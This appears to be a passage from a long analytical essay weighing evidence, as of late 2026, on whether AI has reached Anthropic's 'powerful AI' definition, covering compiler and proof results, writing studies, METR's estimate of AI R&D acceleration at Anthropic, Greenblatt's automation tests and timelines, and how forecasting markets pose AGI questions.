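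*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, by Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini, describes one of the clearest public examples, from February 2026. Sixteen copies of Claude Opus 4.6, working without internet access, wrote a compiler, the program that turns source code into instructions a processor can run. After nearly 2,000 sessions, at a cost of about $20,000, their 100,000 lines of code could compile the Linux operating system for three types of processor. Most programmers couldn't do this at all, and an expert team would have needed much longer.

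The compiler was still worse than the best human work. Its programs ran more slowly than those from GCC, a standard free compiler, even with GCC's optimizations turned off. It relied on GCC for one step in starting Linux. Carlini judged the code reasonable but nowhere near what an expert would write, and late in the project new features often broke old ones. Several generations of models have since replaced the one that wrote the compiler, so the project sets a minimum for what AI can do now.

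The code for the Riemann proof is 170 times as long as the compiler. Its size doesn't prevent it from being correct, because Lean checks every line. Human programmers could never guarantee that ordinary software of that size was correct. But the proof has only one job and will never need a new feature. People who maintain ordinary software have to read its code, and Forshaw estimates that the proof would fill 250,000 printed pages. Alpöge himself expects mathematicians to simplify it massively.

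AI can therefore write difficult codebases from scratch, as the 2024 definition requires, and it beats the best students on short problems. It is less certain whether AI reliably outperforms the world's best programmers on large projects. It probably does when automatic checks can test the work thoroughly. For software that must suit its users and keep working through years of changes, most of the public evidence is companies' descriptions of their own work.

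### Engineering outside software

Engineers who design bridges, engines or chemical plants rarely have an automatic check as good as a proof checker or a test suite. Simulations help, but they leave things out, and a prototype takes months to build and test.

The best evidence comes from chip design, where simulations are unusually reliable. In May 2025 Google DeepMind described AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models propose changes to a program and automatic tests select the best ones. It found unnecessary parts in an arithmetic circuit that specialists had already highly optimized, and Google adopted the change for a forthcoming chip. The improvement was an achievement, though it was a small correction to a human design.

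Clark said in October that AI systems can increasingly operate laboratory equipment remotely and without supervision. This should speed up research on materials and batteries. Operating the equipment is closer to the work of a skilled technician than to that of an engineer who designs it.

The mathematical results of 2026 are not evidence of engineering ability, even though engineers use linear programming to plan factories and the Navier-Stokes equations to model the flow of air and water. A system could settle every open question about an equation without being able to keep a turbine blade from cracking. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports that OpenAI's internal model proved in September that the Navier-Stokes equations can break down. Engineers still use the equations, just as companies can go on using the simplex method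 after the Hirsch result.

A laureate-level standard is also hard to define in engineering. Engineering prizes usually go to people who led a technology from an idea to mass use over decades, with large teams. No AI system has existed long enough to do that. A judge would have to use shorter projects, such as designing a pump to a demanding specification, and have experienced engineers compare the results. Without such comparisons, there is even less evidence on engineering than on biology.

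### Writing

Only the 2024 list includes writing, and its standard is the ability to write extremely good novels. Researchers have to rely on readers to judge the work, and the results depend heavily on which readers they ask and how they prepare the model.

In *Pron vs Prompt* (2024), Marco, Gonzalo and colleagues compared GPT-4 with the prize-winning Argentine novelist Patricio Pron. Each proposed 30 titles, and both wrote a short piece for all 60. In 5,400 assessments, literary critics and scholars rated Pron far higher than GPT-4. The researchers concluded that language models were a long way from challenging a top writer.

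In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers* (2025), Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon asked graduates of leading creative writing programmes and three AI models to imitate 50 award-winning authors in passages of up to 450 words. A group of 159 experts and ordinary readers compared the passages without knowing which were by AI. According to Chakrabarty and Dhillon's *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), the experts preferred the human passage 82.7% of the time when the models worked only from instructions and examples. After the researchers trained a model further on each author's complete works, the experts preferred the AI passage 62% of the time.

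In its usual form, the AI did not meet the requirement to win more than half of its comparisons. It won about 17% of those judged by experts, but it passed after extra training. The 2024 definition seems to allow this training, since Amodei imagines groups of copies specially prepared for particular jobs. Ordinary readers rated the models without extra training much more favorably than the experts did, so the choice of judges could also change the result.

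But the experiment leaves most of Amodei's requirement untested. Its 450-word passages were each about 0.5% of the length of a typical novel, too short to show whether a model can sustain a plot or keep its characters consistent. It also tested imitation, which is easier than inventing a style that others will want to imitate. The human competitors were well-trained writers at the start of their careers, so beating them at imitating a Nobel Prize winner doesn't show that a model writes better than the prize winner.

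The models in these studies are also at least a year old, and those of December 2026 may write much better. In a convincing test, critics would read whole novels, some by AI and some by leading authors, without names on the covers. This would be slow and expensive, and critics might recognise the famous authors' styles. Without such a test, there is evidence that AI fiction may fool experts for a page or two, but too little to judge how well AI writes novels.

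### Choosing what to work on

In most of these fields, AI looks better at solving problems than at deciding which ones are worth solving. Laureates need this research judgement in every field, though neither list includes it. It is hard to test because the value of a research idea may not be clear for years.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tested how well models judge proposals for AI safety research. Each model saw 92 pairs of proposals and had to say which one experts had rated higher. The best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time. The researchers estimated that a human expert would agree 77% of the time, and guessing would give 50%.

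With only 92 pairs, the margin of error on the model's score is about ten percentage points. The model could be no better than guessing, and it is probably worse than the experts. Newer models didn't improve on its score when Sarah Wang repeated the test in November. Two scored near chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra, which supplied the main ideas for the network algorithm that same month, scored slightly below 50%. The same margin of error applies, so Astra's judgement may be no worse than a coin toss. Its score does suggest that a large gain in problem-solving ability has brought no visible gain in this skill.

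This is limited evidence, because the test covers one young field in which experts often disagree, as their own estimated 77% shows. It also measures agreement with current expert opinion, and a brilliant researcher might disagree and turn out to be right. Biologists in 2005 would not necessarily have voted for Charpentier and Doudna's work. Good judgement within a problem may be a separate skill from the one tested, and Claude clearly showed some when it proposed the long chain of theta lifts.

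Still, the result matters for biology and engineering, where choosing the project is a large part of the job. A system with weak judgement could do worse overall than a laureate even if it did every later step better. Weak judgement matters less in mathematics, because people already agree that thousands of open problems are worth solving.

### What the readings imply

Counting fields across the whole industry favors the forecast, because the results came from different models that nobody has combined into one system. An unreleased version of Claude helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and OpenAI's internal model produced the October results. Claude agents found the enzymes, and the writing experiment used a specially trained version of ChatGPT. The leading companies' models are probably similar enough that counting this way changes few of the verdicts, but a strict test would use one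 system in every field.

Even on this generous count, a majority depends on a field where the evidence is weak. Under the 2024 list, AI passes in mathematics and probably in programming, so it needs one more of the five fields. A supporter of the forecast could claim writing, based on 450-word passages. Under the 2025 list, AI needs one more of the four fields besides mathematics and computer science, and the supporter could claim that the enzyme discovery matches a laureate's work. Each argument generalizes far from a single result. But a critic who says that AI has failed in these fields also has little evidence, because hardly anyone has run the right comparison.

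The stricter readings are further from being met, because a system can pass them only if someone has tested it in every field. For the weakest-field reading, those fields would include chemistry and economics, so the evidence available in December 2026 was not enough to confirm that a system met it.

| Reading | 2024 list: smarter than a laureate | 2025 list: matching or exceeding laureates |
|---|---|---|
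| Majority of named fields | Undecided. Mathematics passes and programming probably does. The evidence on biology, engineering and writing is too thin to supply the third field. | Undecided. Mathematics passes and computer science probably does. The evidence on biology and engineering is too thin to supply the third field. |
| Every named field | Not shown, and doubtful. Biology, engineering and whole novels lack a proper test, and experts clearly preferred human writers to ordinary 2025 models. | Not shown. Biology and engineering lack a proper test. |
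| Weakest relevant field | Not shown, and probably not met. Many relevant fields have no test at all, and poor research judgement could hold a system back in several. | Not shown, and doubtful for the same reasons, though a match is enough and novels don't count. |

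## Testing for work that AI could take over

Hardly anyone has compared AI systems with leading biologists or engineers on the same projects, so it may be easier to ask what work AI could do without people. Ryan Greenblatt took this approach in his November 2025 post for Redwood Research. He inferred from Amodei's description that powerful AI could pass three automation tests:

1. AI research: it could fully or almost fully automate AI R&D, advancing AI without human help at least about as fast as human researchers would.
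2. Remote science: in most relevant fields, it could do virtually all the scientific R&D that people in any one company or laboratory can do remotely, once it had enough background information.
3. Office work: it could do the vast majority of white-collar jobs, or parts of jobs, that people can do remotely.

All three tests concern what AI can do, whether or not anyone uses it that way. A system could pass the science test even if there weren't enough chips to run it in every laboratory at once. In the AI research test, the supply of computing power and data is fixed, so the system doesn't have to build chip factories or collect measurements from the physical world.

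By Greenblatt's rule, the forecast is clearly false if AI obviously can't do any of this work at the start of July 2027. He expected this outcome when he gave powerful AI a 6% chance of arriving by early 2027.

The rule can disprove the forecast but can't confirm it. Greenblatt presents the tests as consequences of the definition. If powerful AI must be able to do all three kinds of work and no system can do any of them, powerful AI doesn't exist. But a system might pass the tests without being powerful AI. Thousands of competent, fast AI researchers could perhaps automate AI R&D without being smarter than a Nobel Prize winner at anything. And if Greenblatt inferred too much from Amodei's text, a system could be powerful AI and still fail the tests.

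### From the definition to the tests

The case for the AI research test is good. Amodei doesn't name AI research as a field, but most of it consists of programming, mathematics and experiments on computers. A system that met the 2024 definition should be able to do this work. It might still choose poor experiments, since neither list of properties includes research judgement.

The 2025 list has no requirement for copies or speed, but the omission hardly matters for AI research. Five thousand copies working around the clock at human speed would do as much work as 21,000 full-time employees, which is probably more than the research staff of any AI company.

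The science test depends on a bigger assumption, that if a single model is "smarter than a Nobel Prize winner", many copies of it can together do everything a company's researchers do. People in a large company think in different ways and catch one another's mistakes, but copies of one model may not.

Suppose a reviewer misses a certain kind of error one time in ten. Three such reviewers whose mistakes are independent will all miss it only one time in a thousand. If the three are copies with the same blind spot, they may all miss it one time in ten, and adding more copies wouldn't help.

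Greenblatt considers this problem in a footnote. Amodei may not have meant his forecast to include the varied thinking of a large company, and may believe that scientific progress depends on it. In that case AI could do any single job but would need a lot of human help to do the work of a whole company. Greenblatt sets this reading aside because it doesn't fit the phrase "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

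The phrase "country of geniuses" is only a summary, and the geniuses could conceivably all be identical. Amodei's sixth property supports Greenblatt's assumption better, because specially trained groups of copies would have at least some variety, but Greenblatt leaves that property out when he quotes the definition. The 2025 list drops it too, so someone who accepts only that list could reasonably reject his assumption. That would also weaken the AI research test, because large teams also do AI research.

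The office-work test counts jobs, so it doesn't need the assumption. It follows from the 2024 definition, in which the system does everything a remote worker does, and does it better than the most capable humans. Greenblatt relaxes this by requiring only the vast majority of jobs. The 2025 list is a weaker basis for the test because it requires high ability in academic disciplines and skill with a computer. A system could have both abilities and still be poor at negotiating a contract or calming an angry customer.

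Greenblatt's figure of perhaps more than 25% of America's remote white-collar work is plausible for the 2024 definition. That definition implies that AI could do the work of at least 20 million people, even if each copy works only office hours. If 60 million Americans have remote white-collar jobs, 20 million is a third of them.

### What the tests add and leave out

Automation tests avoid most of the problems with "most relevant fields". Nobody has to list the fields, weight them or choose a kind of average, because the work determines how much each skill matters. If AI research requires good judgement about experiments, a system without it will fail however good it is at mathematics. Skills the work never requires, such as writing novels, don't count.

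The science test still contains the words "most of the relevant fields", so part of the problem remains. A judge would have to decide whether a system passes if it can do the remote work of a drug company and a software company but not that of an aircraft maker. The AI research test doesn't require that decision.

Greenblatt's tests also include requirements that are in neither Amodei's list nor Anthropic's. AI must work almost entirely without people and keep up with the pace of human research, and the unit of assessment is a whole company. The tests drop writing novels, proving unsolved theorems and controlling robots. Like both lists, they set no limit on cost.

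### A timeline that Anthropic might have expected

Greenblatt also wanted predictions that people could check before the final deadline. He knew of none from Anthropic about early 2026 except Amodei's remarks about how much code AI would write, so he drew up a timeline on the company's behalf. He assumed that progress would be fairly smooth and that powerful AI would finish training at the start of March 2027.

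Greenblatt based the timeline on *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario in which AI increasingly speeds up its own development. Kokotajlo and colleagues considered 2027 the most likely single year for AGI, though their median dates were somewhat later. In Greenblatt's reading, the scenario reaches powerful AI in September 2027. He judged that AI in October 2025 was about where the scenario had placed it in June 2025, 27 months before that point. To reach powerful AI by March 2027, AI would have to make those 27 months of progress in 17 months.

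The table shows what this fast timeline required and what Greenblatt expected. Task lengths are for engineering work inside an AI company. Each is the time a typical engineer with the right skills, but no special knowledge of the project, would need for tasks that AI completes more than half the time. Greenblatt's figures for March, June and September 2026 are calculated from his starting value of 1.5 hours and the doubling time of about 5.5 months that he gave in reply to a reader.

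| Date | Fast timeline: speed-up of research engineers | Fast timeline: task length | Greenblatt's own expectation |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 1.3 times | 1.5 hours | 1.5 hours or slightly less |
| March 2026 | 1.8 times | one day | about 3 hours |
| June 2026 | almost 3 times | two weeks | about 4 hours |
| September 2026 | about 5 times | many months | about 6 hours |
| December 2026 | research engineering fully or almost fully automated | no practical limit | nearly a day, with engineers sped up 1.75 times |

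Greenblatt defines a fivefold speed-up as AI being as useful to the company as having all its research engineers do everything five times faster, including designing software and sitting in meetings. The engineers wouldn't necessarily produce five times as much, because they might also have to wait for computing power.

He tied the dates to concrete tasks. In June 2026, AI would usually succeed at writing efficient, production-ready software to run a large language model on an unfamiliar type of chip. By September, it could do the job of a junior research engineer with a little management. In October or November, it would usually succeed at rewriting the compiler for the programming language Rust from scratch, with similar performance. It would automate AI R&D in February 2027, a month before powerful AI arrived.

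Greenblatt expected progress to be three to four times slower than in the fast timeline, so that December 2026 would look like that timeline's March. His main reason was METR's trend in time horizons. The fast timeline requires time horizons to grow from a day to two working weeks between March and June, which is more than three doublings in three months. At the time, METR's long-run estimate was one doubling every seven months.

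He also doubted that AI would speed up its own development soon enough to break the trend. He estimated that making engineers ten times faster might speed up AI progress by only about 70%, because research also depends on ideas and on computing power for experiments. A large enough breakthrough could produce faster progress, but he thought those happened about once a decade. He expected the many remaining skills that are hard to automate to delay full automation even after AI could do most of an engineer's work.

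One reader checked the 6% with Laplace's rule of succession, a formula for the chance that an unbroken run will continue. METR's trend had held for about six years, so the rule gives it a 78% chance (7/8 × 8/9) of holding for two more. If half of the remaining 22% represents faster progress, the chance of a speedup is 11%. Many such speedups would be too small for Anthropic's forecast to come true, so 6% seems reasonable by this method.

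Another reader objected that recent models suggested a doubling time of about 3.5 months. Greenblatt conceded that his figure of 5.5 months might be somewhat too long, but replied that the fast timeline required a doubling time of less than one month.

### How fast Anthropic's models improved

The best evidence on whether AI development has sped up is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its employees, though Anthropic removed much of the key evidence from the public version. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

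The main public measurement is an index that combines many benchmark scores. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR found that the index had risen 1.9 times as fast for Anthropic's models since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including every developer's models gave 1.4. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

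METR guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. But METR also thinks other factors probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of AI ability by April, and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. AI progress can therefore accelerate without AI doing the research.

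Including models that the public can't use changes the result. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that public models alone could suggest steady progress except for one sudden jump when Anthropic's Mythos models arrived. Anthropic's internal models make that explanation much harder to believe.

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises Anthropic's own threshold for this kind of acceleration. It requires that Anthropic observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and that the cause is plausibly AI rather than growth in computing power or other inputs.

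In the public version of an August document, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that the mid-July models had already crossed the threshold.

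In early November, Anthropic wrote in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 10, it said in an amended filing that it had met the threshold. It based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic had probably crossed the threshold already.

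Anthropic's announcement is not evidence that AI had passed any of Greenblatt's tests. The threshold can be met when a doubling is only expected, and even if a doubling has been observed, people could still be doing essential parts of the work.

### From faster models to faster researchers

A doubling of the pace at which models improve implies that the people who build them have much more than doubled their speed, because progress also depends on things other than researchers. Cotra explains this relationship in two steps, with help from Greenblatt on the modelling.

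Models get better because companies use more computing power to train them and because researchers find better methods. If growth in computing power continues at its old pace, better methods have to supply all the acceleration. Let s be the share of normal progress that comes from better methods, and P the new overall pace compared with the old one. The pace of improvement in methods must then rise by a factor of

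k = 1 + (P − 1)/s.

If P is 2 and s is between one half and two-thirds, k is between 2.5 and 3, which matches Cotra's estimate.

Finding better methods takes researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra uses a simple economic model in which the two matter equally. With a fixed amount of computing power, the pace of discovery grows with the square root of labour, so labour has to speed up by k² to make discovery k times faster. Because the size of the acceleration and AI's part in it are uncertain, she uses a range of 2 to 3 for k and gets a labour speed-up of about 4 to 9 times.

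The same formulas show how much depends on METR's estimate:

| Overall pace of model progress | Required pace of better methods | Required speed-up of research labour |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times, near METR's low end | 1.5 to 1.6 times | 2 to 3 times |
| 1.4 times, with all developers' models | 1.6 to 1.8 times | about 3 times |
| 2 times, METR's main conclusion | 2.5 to 3 times | 6 to 9 times |
| 3 times, near METR's high end | 4 to 5 times | 16 to 25 times |

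These figures assume that AI causes the whole acceleration. Cotra thinks the present speed-up may be about tenfold, because researchers use up easy discoveries faster when progress accelerates and then need more labour to keep up the pace. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12-fold.

Greenblatt's own rule of thumb gives a similar answer. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate from METR's estimates that AI is making progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Greenblatt expected this effect from making engineers ten times faster. If his rule also works in reverse, engineers were already about ten times faster, which is more than the fivefold gain that the fast timeline required in September and far more than the 1.75 times he expected by the end of the year. He had put the probability of a speed-up of more than ten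 times by then at only about 15%.

That would be a serious error in his forecast, but the tenfold figure is an inference from benchmark scores. The figure also depends on how much labour matters compared with computing power, which nobody has measured well. The benchmarks cover tasks that a computer or language model can grade, and METR warns that progress on messier work may not have accelerated as much.

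More direct evidence also has problems. METR (May 2026) judged that an Anthropic staff survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because the sample was small and people are bad at estimating how much AI helps them. It also objected that Anthropic's argument did not account for the possibility of a large acceleration before full automation.

Code output alone is also not enough to establish how much work AI could take over. Thomas Kwa of METR has modelled how growth in Anthropic's code output relates to the speed-up of its researchers, though some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions. If engineers spend half their time coding and every piece of code still needs the same amount of other work, even instant coding can only double their output. A larger increase means that AI is also speeding up the other work, or that people are writing code they once wouldn't have thought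 worth the effort. In the second case, code output grows much faster than useful research.

Research can also speed up greatly without full automation. Suppose people do only 5% of the work they used to do, and AI does the rest almost instantly. Research could then go 20 times faster, but it would stop if the people left.

### What AI finishes without help

Greenblatt's timeline also requires AI to complete tasks of certain lengths alone, and the record supports this part of the timeline much less. OpenAI announced in its September report, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), that it had reached its goal of an automated research intern, which it defined as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition doesn't include a success rate.

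In a November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed without help 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference software, which runs trained models.

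A success rate of 46% on such tasks suggests a 50% time horizon of about three hours, or slightly less. The fast timeline required a horizon of many months by September, and even Greenblatt's slower forecast implies one of almost seven hours by October. The inference result counts especially against the fast timeline, because writing inference software was one of the tasks AI should usually have managed by June.

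The comparison isn't exact. Greenblatt's figures are for a random sample of engineering tasks, while OpenAI counted research tasks that its staff had chosen to hand over. The staff may have chosen mostly tasks that suited the agents, or many that the agents were likely to fail, because a failed attempt takes up little staff time. OpenAI's agents may also be better or worse at this work than Anthropic's. But these differences would have to be enormous to turn three hours into several months.

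Tests with easily checked answers give very different results. METR's 50% time horizon for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026, was about 12 hours, close to the 16 hours Greenblatt projected for the end of the year. *METR Time Horizons* reports that the horizons of models since 2024 have doubled about every three and a half months, which is roughly a tenfold increase each year.

Greenblatt halves METR's time horizons to estimate them for work inside an AI company. This gives Opus 4.6 about six hours, not far short of the full day that the fast timeline required in March. If time horizons kept doubling every three and a half months, a December 2026 model would reach about 87 hours on METR's tasks and 43 hours inside a company. Those 43 hours, about one working week, would be five times what Greenblatt expected but much less than the fast timeline required.

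On some software projects, AI has done work that would take a person far longer than a week. In April, Greenblatt (2026) wrote in *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* that he expected 50% time horizons of years to decades by the end of 2026 for fairly difficult software engineering tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. The C compiler that Claude wrote in February is a good example of such a task. It resembles the Rust compiler that the fast timeline placed in October or November, but it didn't perform as well as the timeline required.

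This success may come partly from how such projects divide into many small pieces. A team that knew little about the whole project could also build one if each piece had clear instructions and a test. If so, a long time horizon on a compiler would be weak evidence of how well AI would do on a research project in which each step depends on judging the previous one.

In the same month, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview had completed two of three AI research tasks that would take an expert more than 40 hours. This is evidence that AI can sometimes do longer research too, although three tasks are too few to establish a success rate.

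Estimates of AI's time horizon in late 2026 therefore range from about three hours to many years, depending on the kind of work. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) concluded in August that time horizons were a weak guide to when AI would automate coding, because nobody knows what length of task corresponds to full automation, or whether any finite length does. They prefer to track how much AI speeds up software engineers, which is closer to what the AI research test is about but harder to measure.

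By autumn 2026, the record matched neither of Greenblatt's timelines. AI was probably speeding up researchers by well more than he had forecast, and may have exceeded the speed-up that the fast timeline required in September. But OpenAI's agents were behind both timelines on ordinary research tasks. A mainly human research team could produce this combination by running many agents at once and using only the successful results. OpenAI's median researcher was using $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, and some used as much as $23,000, which was enough to cover many failed runs.

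### How close AI is to the first test

AI had not passed the AI research test by autumn 2026. As METR understood it, AI could not yet make major contributions to the core of model training on its own. Anthropic's researchers told METR that there were "signs of life" suggesting such contributions could come soon. At OpenAI, people still set the priorities, judged which ideas to pursue and decided whether to scale up a system. The fast timeline has AI automating research engineering in December, but there is no public evidence of this.

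But several forecasters now expect AI to pass the test much sooner than they used to. Lifland and colleagues forecast when a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will arrive, which they define as the point when a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. Before METR's report, Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of anyone in the group, gave this a 50% chance before 2029. Now everyone in the group thinks it will probably happen in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow AI development substantially.

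Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolated from Anthropic's data that Claude would lead the company's internal research by mid-2027 and could almost fully automate it by the end of that year. If he is right, AI would pass the AI research test after the June 2027 deadline in Anthropic's web post, but perhaps by the end of 2027. Powerful AI could take longer, because Greenblatt places it halfway between the Superhuman AI Researcher and an AI that can do any remote job.

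Greenblatt's 6% is also out of date. In April 2026 he raised his probability that AI would fully automate AI R&D by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%. In the title of a post listed in 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, he says he would "radically shorten" his timelines if Anthropic's employees had really become four times more productive. Cotra's calculation suggests that they have. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

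His original post contains a rule for a much larger revision. If engineers were about three times faster in June 2026 and AI usually completed tasks that take several weeks, he would raise the chance of powerful AI by early 2027 to about 15%. He would still put the 50% point at the start of 2031. Engineers may well have been that much faster by June, but OpenAI's data suggest that AI wasn't usually completing tasks that long, so the rule doesn't clearly apply.

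A test in July 2027 should directly measure whether AI can do the work without people, since neither a benchmark nor a speed-up can show this. An AI company could give two teams the same starting model and equal budgets for computing power. One team would be its best researchers working without AI help, and the other would be AI that could ask people only rare questions about priorities. After three months, each team would train a new model, and outsiders would compare the two models on tests chosen in advance. The AI would pass if its team's model were about as good as the researchers' model or better.

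## How forecasting platforms have posed the question

Forecasting platforms need criteria that someone can apply in a few minutes. A contest between an AI company's best researchers and its AI would take months and a great deal of computing power, so questions about something like powerful AI have relied on evidence that is easier to get, such as polls, company announcements, exam scores and prizes.

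### How Manifold and Metaculus work

On Manifold, anyone can create a market on almost any question. Traders buy and sell shares with play money called mana. A "yes" share pays one mana if the answer is yes, so a price of 0.07 mana means traders see about a 7% chance. The person who created the market writes the rules and normally decides the outcome, though the site's moderators can take over. Manifold reports that its forecasts are on average within four percentage points of the true probability. That figure covers all kinds of questions, including many with obvious answers, so it is weak evidence of accuracy in markets where traders disagree about what the question means.

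Metaculus, which has no trading, combines the probabilities or dates its users submit into a single forecast, as The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* explains. For date questions, the headline figure is the median. *Long list of AI questions* contrasts Metaculus's explicit, rigorous questions with Manifold's "anything goes" attitude.

Kalshi and Polymarket are large exchanges where people bet real money. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*, a staff member decides each question at Kalshi, while at Polymarket the owners of a cryptocurrency vote and those on the losing side forfeit coins to the winners. Neither method prevents disputes over wording, even when the term is much simpler than "smarter than a Nobel Prize winner". Polymarket traders bet more than $100 million on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear a suit.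 A menswear expert said the jacket he then wore met the technical definition of a suit, but that most people wouldn't think of it as one. The voters switched sides several times before they settled on no.

### No market on the forecast itself

As of early December 2026, neither Manifold nor Metaculus appears to have a question that uses Amodei's definition of powerful AI or Anthropic's 2025 list. The nearest is Manifold's *AI Singularity (props)*, a group of small markets whose description mentions "Dario Amodei's AGI forecast for 2026-27". Amodei avoids the term AGI, and none of the markets tests for the properties he listed. Their topics include company announcements, a creative writing leaderboard and an international agreement.

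Other AI forecasts have received more attention. Manifold's *Which "AI 2027" predictions will be right by Late 2026?* splits the scenario by Kokotajlo and his colleagues into separate claims. In March 2026 traders gave a 70% chance that the leading AI company's annual revenue would reach $45 billion, 48% that AI would be able to do everything a computer science degree teaches, and 9% that China would nationalise its AI research. The creator promised to avoid questions that nobody could resolve accurately, but the one about the degree would be very hard to resolve accurately.

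AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) grades well-known predictions against written criteria. In September it listed 11, including Amodei's prediction about how much code AI would write, which it marked as a miss. The list did not include Anthropic's forecast of powerful AI.

One likely reason is that writing the rules would take far more work than publishing a date without a definition. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026), a Korean article whose title asks whether the "AGI 2027" prediction will be scored, examines the *State of AI Report* that the investor Nathan Benaich published in October 2026. The last of Benaich's nine predictions for the next 12 months was "AGI 2027", with no definition. Lee contrasts it with a survey of experts and experienced forecasters from April and May, which defined AGI as AI that beats the top 10% of experts at 90% of non-physical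 work and costs at most five times as much as a person. Their median date was 2050. The two dates are 23 years apart, but Benaich may have had a much weaker system in mind, so nobody can tell how much he and the panel disagree.

### Questions that a poll decides

In 2023 Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that in two or three years, someone who talked to an AI model for an hour or so might find it "basically like a generally well educated human". A Manifold user turned the remark into a market, *Will we have an AGI as smart as a "generally educated human"*, with a deadline at the end of 2025. After the market closed, the creator would run a one-week poll on whether such an AGI existed and resolve the market according to the result.

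The creator had added the word AGI and dropped the hour-long conversation, which made the claim much harder to satisfy. The leading models of late 2025 could probably have held an ordinary hour-long conversation as well as an educated person, but in December 2025, shortly before the poll, traders gave the market only a 7% chance of resolving yes. One trader complained that the creator had confused whether AI would become good at conversation with whether Manifold's users would call that AGI. Another asked whether the poll would quote Amodei's actual claim.

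Traders also argued about what "smart" and "general" meant. One pointed out that OpenAI's o1 model had outscored the best human on a Turkish medical exam, and another thought the claim was clearly already true. A sceptic replied by asking how many times the letter L appears in "allele", a kind of question language models often got wrong. One participant asked whether a "generally educated human" meant a high school graduate, and was told that it probably meant the median US citizen but that voters would decide. Another trader bet on no because AI would probably reach the level but "too few will admit it".

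The vote measured how a group of Manifold users understood the word AGI in early 2026. A yes would not have shown that powerful AI existed, because a generally educated person is far less capable than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields. Voters could have chosen no even if powerful AI did exist, either because a company was keeping the system secret or because they insisted that AGI needs a body. The rules also didn't stop traders from voting for the side they had bet on.

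Manifold's *What will be the first year that a poll majority says had AGI* is a market that relies on a yearly poll and stays open until more than half the voters agree that AGI existed in the previous year. Its creator argues that nobody knows which definition people will eventually adopt, so the market should leave the definition to them. This is a reasonable way to study how the meaning of AGI changes, but it would be a poor way to judge Anthropic's forecast, because the text dates from March 2025 and its meaning shouldn't depend on how people talk in 2028. The market also depends on one person remembering to run the poll every January. When the creator took a break from the site, another user had to run the poll for 2024.

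### Questions about company announcements

Several markets avoid defining AGI and instead resolve on whether an AI company declares that it has built it. Those in the *AI Singularity* group resolve yes if a company officially claims before January 1, 2027 to have achieved AGI by its own definition. In May 2026, the markets for Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI were each priced at 14%, and the one for Google DeepMind at 12%.

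Each company therefore has a different standard. OpenAI's definition requires systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Anthropic has no comparable definition, so the AI model that manages the markets proposed requiring either general intelligence that matches humans' or high levels on what it called Anthropic's "Autonomous Scaling Levels (ASL)". No such scale exists; ASL stands for AI Safety Level, and the levels concern how dangerous a model could be and what precautions it needs.

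A market that resolves on whether a company announces AGI measures what the company says, which can differ from what it has built. Anthropic could announce a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" without using the word AGI, and traders would argue about whether that counted. A company that wanted publicity or investment could claim AGI for a model that fell far short of Amodei's description.

Small differences in wording also affect the forecasts. In August 2025, Manifold traders gave a 23% chance that OpenAI would claim or hint by the end of the year that it had AGI, but only a 6% chance that any major laboratory would officially declare it. In October 2025, Metaculus forecasters gave a 1% chance that a major laboratory would claim AGI that year. A narrower Metaculus question, on whether OpenAI would claim within 30 days of releasing GPT-5 that the model was AGI, resolved as "no".

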